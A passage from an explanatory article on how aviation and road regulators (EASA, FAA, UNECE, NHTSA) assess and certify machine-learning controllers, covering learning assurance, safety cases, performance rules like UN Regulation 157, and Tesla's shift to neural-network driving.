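**5. Verify the implemented model.** The aircraft's computer may store numbers less precisely than the one used for training, so the developer has to show that the conversion hasn't made the model worse. If a weight of 2.9 became 3 in the one-unit braking network, for example, the car would start braking 3 metres earlier at 30 metres per second. Engineers face the same problem when they compile source code. If the hardware later changes, the developer must also reassess which evidence still applies.

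The fifth step replaces its counterpart fairly well, since engineers can compare both versions of the model on the same inputs. The first three steps mostly show that the developer worked carefully. Only the fourth measures how the trained model behaves, and it can easily miss an unintended function that is rarely active.

Developers can avoid the problem by writing the logic by hand. EASA notes in the second issue of its concept paper on AI (2024) that some applicants are returning to knowledge-based AI because of aviation's high safety standards.

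### What the European rules cover so far

Learning assurance comes from EASA's guidance, and the binding rules are still in preparation. EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AVweb reported from an EASA conference in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

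EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, distinguishes four levels of AI:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

EASA's proposed rules cover Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with them. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025), the rules deal with supervised learning, in which developers supply the correct outputs, and unsupervised learning, in which they don't. The rules don't cover an agent that learned from reward and flies without human supervision.

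EASA has begun to consider such agents. On 3 June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, open for consultation until 12 August. EASA (2026) says this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. Because it covers symbolic AI, some hand-programmed agents, presumably including those with beliefs and plans, may also have to satisfy rules written for AI.

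Until the rules are final, EASA handles each application separately, with conditions based on its guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report two initial restrictions. The network must not perform a function at Level A or B, the two most critical software levels, and developers must train it by supervised learning before it enters service. The ACAS Xu networks meet the training condition because they learned to imitate a table, but collision avoidance might still be too critical. The FrozenLake agent would fail the training condition, whatever had been proved about it.

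### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA started with individual products instead of general guidance. One principle in its roadmap briefing (FAA, 2024) is to use as much existing regulation as possible. But the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The agency therefore keeps the usual process and negotiates new kinds of evidence within it.

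Collins Aerospace, the employer of one of Bezzecchi's co-authors, went through this process with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only Level D.

Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operating domain, the data and the training. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets the airworthiness rules. Their agreement fits Dmitriev and colleagues' conclusion that a fixed network can meet everything DO-178C requires at Level D. The agreement doesn't establish what evidence would be enough for a network that steers the aircraft.

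The FAA wants developers to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the finished model, and to show that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones;
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain;
- the error to expect when it makes predictions;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly;
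- whether the data covers all valid inputs.

The fifth is easy to calculate for the one-unit braking network. An error of 1 metre per second in the measured speed moves the braking threshold by 3 metres. This figure helps in choosing a speed sensor, but the threshold itself can still be wrong, as it is at 30 metres per second.

The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C, and manufacturers hope for a machine learning standard that both will accept too. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been working on one, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

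The standard's first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for Levels A and B. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its own rules, and the FAA objects that it focuses on the development process instead of the deployed model.

### Road vehicles

Some rules for automated driving bypass the code and set requirements for what the vehicle does. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. If another car cuts in at a lower speed, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

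time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 is a delay in seconds. (The other car must also have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds.) Multiplying both sides by v gives

gap > v²/(2 × 6) + 0.35v

This is the written braking rule from the first section, minus the car's length, because the gap here is measured from bumper to bumper. At a speed difference of 12 metres per second, the car must avoid a collision if the gap is more than 16.2 metres. The regulation uses the formula to set the required outcome, so it applies equally to a programmed car and a neural one.

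Because test drivers can try only some speeds and gaps, Regulation 157 also requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety work. The UN forum that issued it later drafted a global regulation for automated driving, with a vote scheduled for June 2026. The draft combines a safety argument, audits, tests, and reports from vehicles in service.

Other authorities set targets for overall safety. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/T rule, showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 3.4 years for a thousand vehicles driving day and night. This is far more feasible than the billions of hours needed in aviation, but a manufacturer still couldn't repeat it for every software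 update.

Two voluntary standards help manufacturers build the argument. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which consists of claims about the vehicle, evidence for them, and reasoning that connects the two. For example, a manufacturer might claim that the car detects pedestrians at night, cite tests with people in dark clothing, and explain why those tests are representative. The standard prescribes topics to cover but mostly lets the developer choose the methods.

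ISO/PAS 8800:2024, which ONR's *Characterisation of AI* lists among the current international standards, covers AI in road vehicles. It adds AI-specific guidance, on topics such as data and safety arguments, to the car industry's existing safety standards. The aviation and road approaches overlap somewhat. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the drafters of ED-324, the aviation standard, also drew on UL 4600, which covers autonomous vehicles.

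### Tesla's move from written to learned driving

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), changed from largely hand-written decision rules to learned decision-making. In the release notes for version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla said that a single neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced over 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

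An earlier recall shows how regulators could deal with this behaviour when it was programmed by hand. Tesla had written a function that let the car roll through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Its 2022 recall report to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, listed the conditions for this, including that the car detected no moving traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The recall affected about 54,000 vehicles, and Tesla fixed the problem by disabling the function.

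If a network learns to roll through stop signs by imitating human drivers, nobody can produce such a list or stop the behavior by disabling a single function. The developer would have to retrain the network or add a programmed check, then test the car again.

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority had to approve the switch to a neural network. NHTSA can investigate afterwards. In October 2024 it opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. It set out to examine:

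- how well the system detects and responds to poor visibility;
- whether there had been similar crashes;
- when and why Tesla had made relevant updates, and how Tesla had assessed their effect on safety.

These questions are about behaviour, incidents and changes, so they apply whether code or weights make the decisions. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before version 12 reached customers, so we can't tell from the four crashes whether learned driving is safer or more dangerous than the code it replaced.

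In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, after reports that the system had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes. Opening an investigation does not mean NHTSA has found the system defective.

### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

The approaches differ in what a developer has to show, and each leaves a different gap:

| | Prescribed process | Argued safety case | Measured performance |
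|---|---|---|---|
| Example | EASA's learning assurance | UL 4600 | The cut-in requirement in UN Regulation 157 |
| What the developer shows | Each required step was completed | The evidence supports the safety claims | The vehicle behaves as required |
| Main advantage | Two developers face the same demands | It can fit an unusual design | It applies to code and weights alike |
| Main gap | A careful process can produce a bad model | A persuasive argument can overlook a hazard | Tests and driving records may miss rare failures |

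None of these replaces the proofs described earlier, but each could use such proofs. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA is monitoring formal methods as a possible way to meet its objectives. In a safety case, a proof that a small network brakes whenever the gap is shorter than required would be much stronger evidence than a thousand successful tests.

The three approaches also differ in how they treat systems that keep learning. Aviation's prescribed processes currently exclude them. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, and intends to approve only learned AI at first. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri that the company locks its model before loading it into an aircraft, so the aircraft itself doesn't learn. The company can collect more data and install an improved model later.

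UL 4600 requires the developer to keep the safety case up to date as the system changes. If the weights changed every hour, people couldn't review each new version, so the case would have to depend on something that stays fixed, such as a guard. A performance record would also become outdated, because it was collected with the old weights. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to check whether a software update affects a vehicle's approval, which is practical for occasional updates but not for continuous learning.

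### Has anyone approved a learned controller for a critical function?

EASA's exclusion of Levels A and B rules this out in European civil aviation for now. The products closest to approval only give pilots information. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected a system that warns of runway overruns to be approved first, followed by one that detects traffic.

Daedalean was seeking approval for its traffic detection at Level C. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported that regulators had completed two of four audits and that certification was expected by the end of that year. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, later said that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. He added that its safety would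 be assessed continuously in service.

Learned systems already steer and brake cars in traffic. Tesla certified its cars itself, and the safety argument depends heavily on an attentive driver. The cars' presence on the road therefore doesn't mean that an authority examined the network and found it safe enough to drive alone.

### Too strict or too weak?

Some people in the industry think regulators pay too much attention to the technology. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker named Ford argues that engineers should judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it uses a network or ordinary code. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if Europe and the United States demand different evidence, the duplicated work could make machine learning too expensive to use in aircraft. Delay can also lead to deaths, and EASA itself says some AI applications offer safety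 improvements that conventional methods cannot.

Ford's argument works best for functions like the cruising-altitude advice, where errors are easy to measure and a pilot can ignore a bad suggestion. Using it for critical functions would mean requiring less evidence for a network than engineers already expect for ordinary code, which they don't judge by tests alone.

Others think the new evidence is too weak. A European pilots' association calls black-box systems unsuitable, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The FAA objects to the draft standard because a developer could define the domain carefully, document every image and repeat the training exactly, and still produce a network with a dangerous fault. A careful process can also produce ordinary software with a dangerous fault, but a reviewer can read that software's code.

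Human oversight doesn't fully make up for this. EASA acknowledges that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little. A pilot can sensibly reject a strange cruising altitude after a minute's thought, but has little time to work out whether the network is wrong when a collision warning leaves ten seconds to respond.
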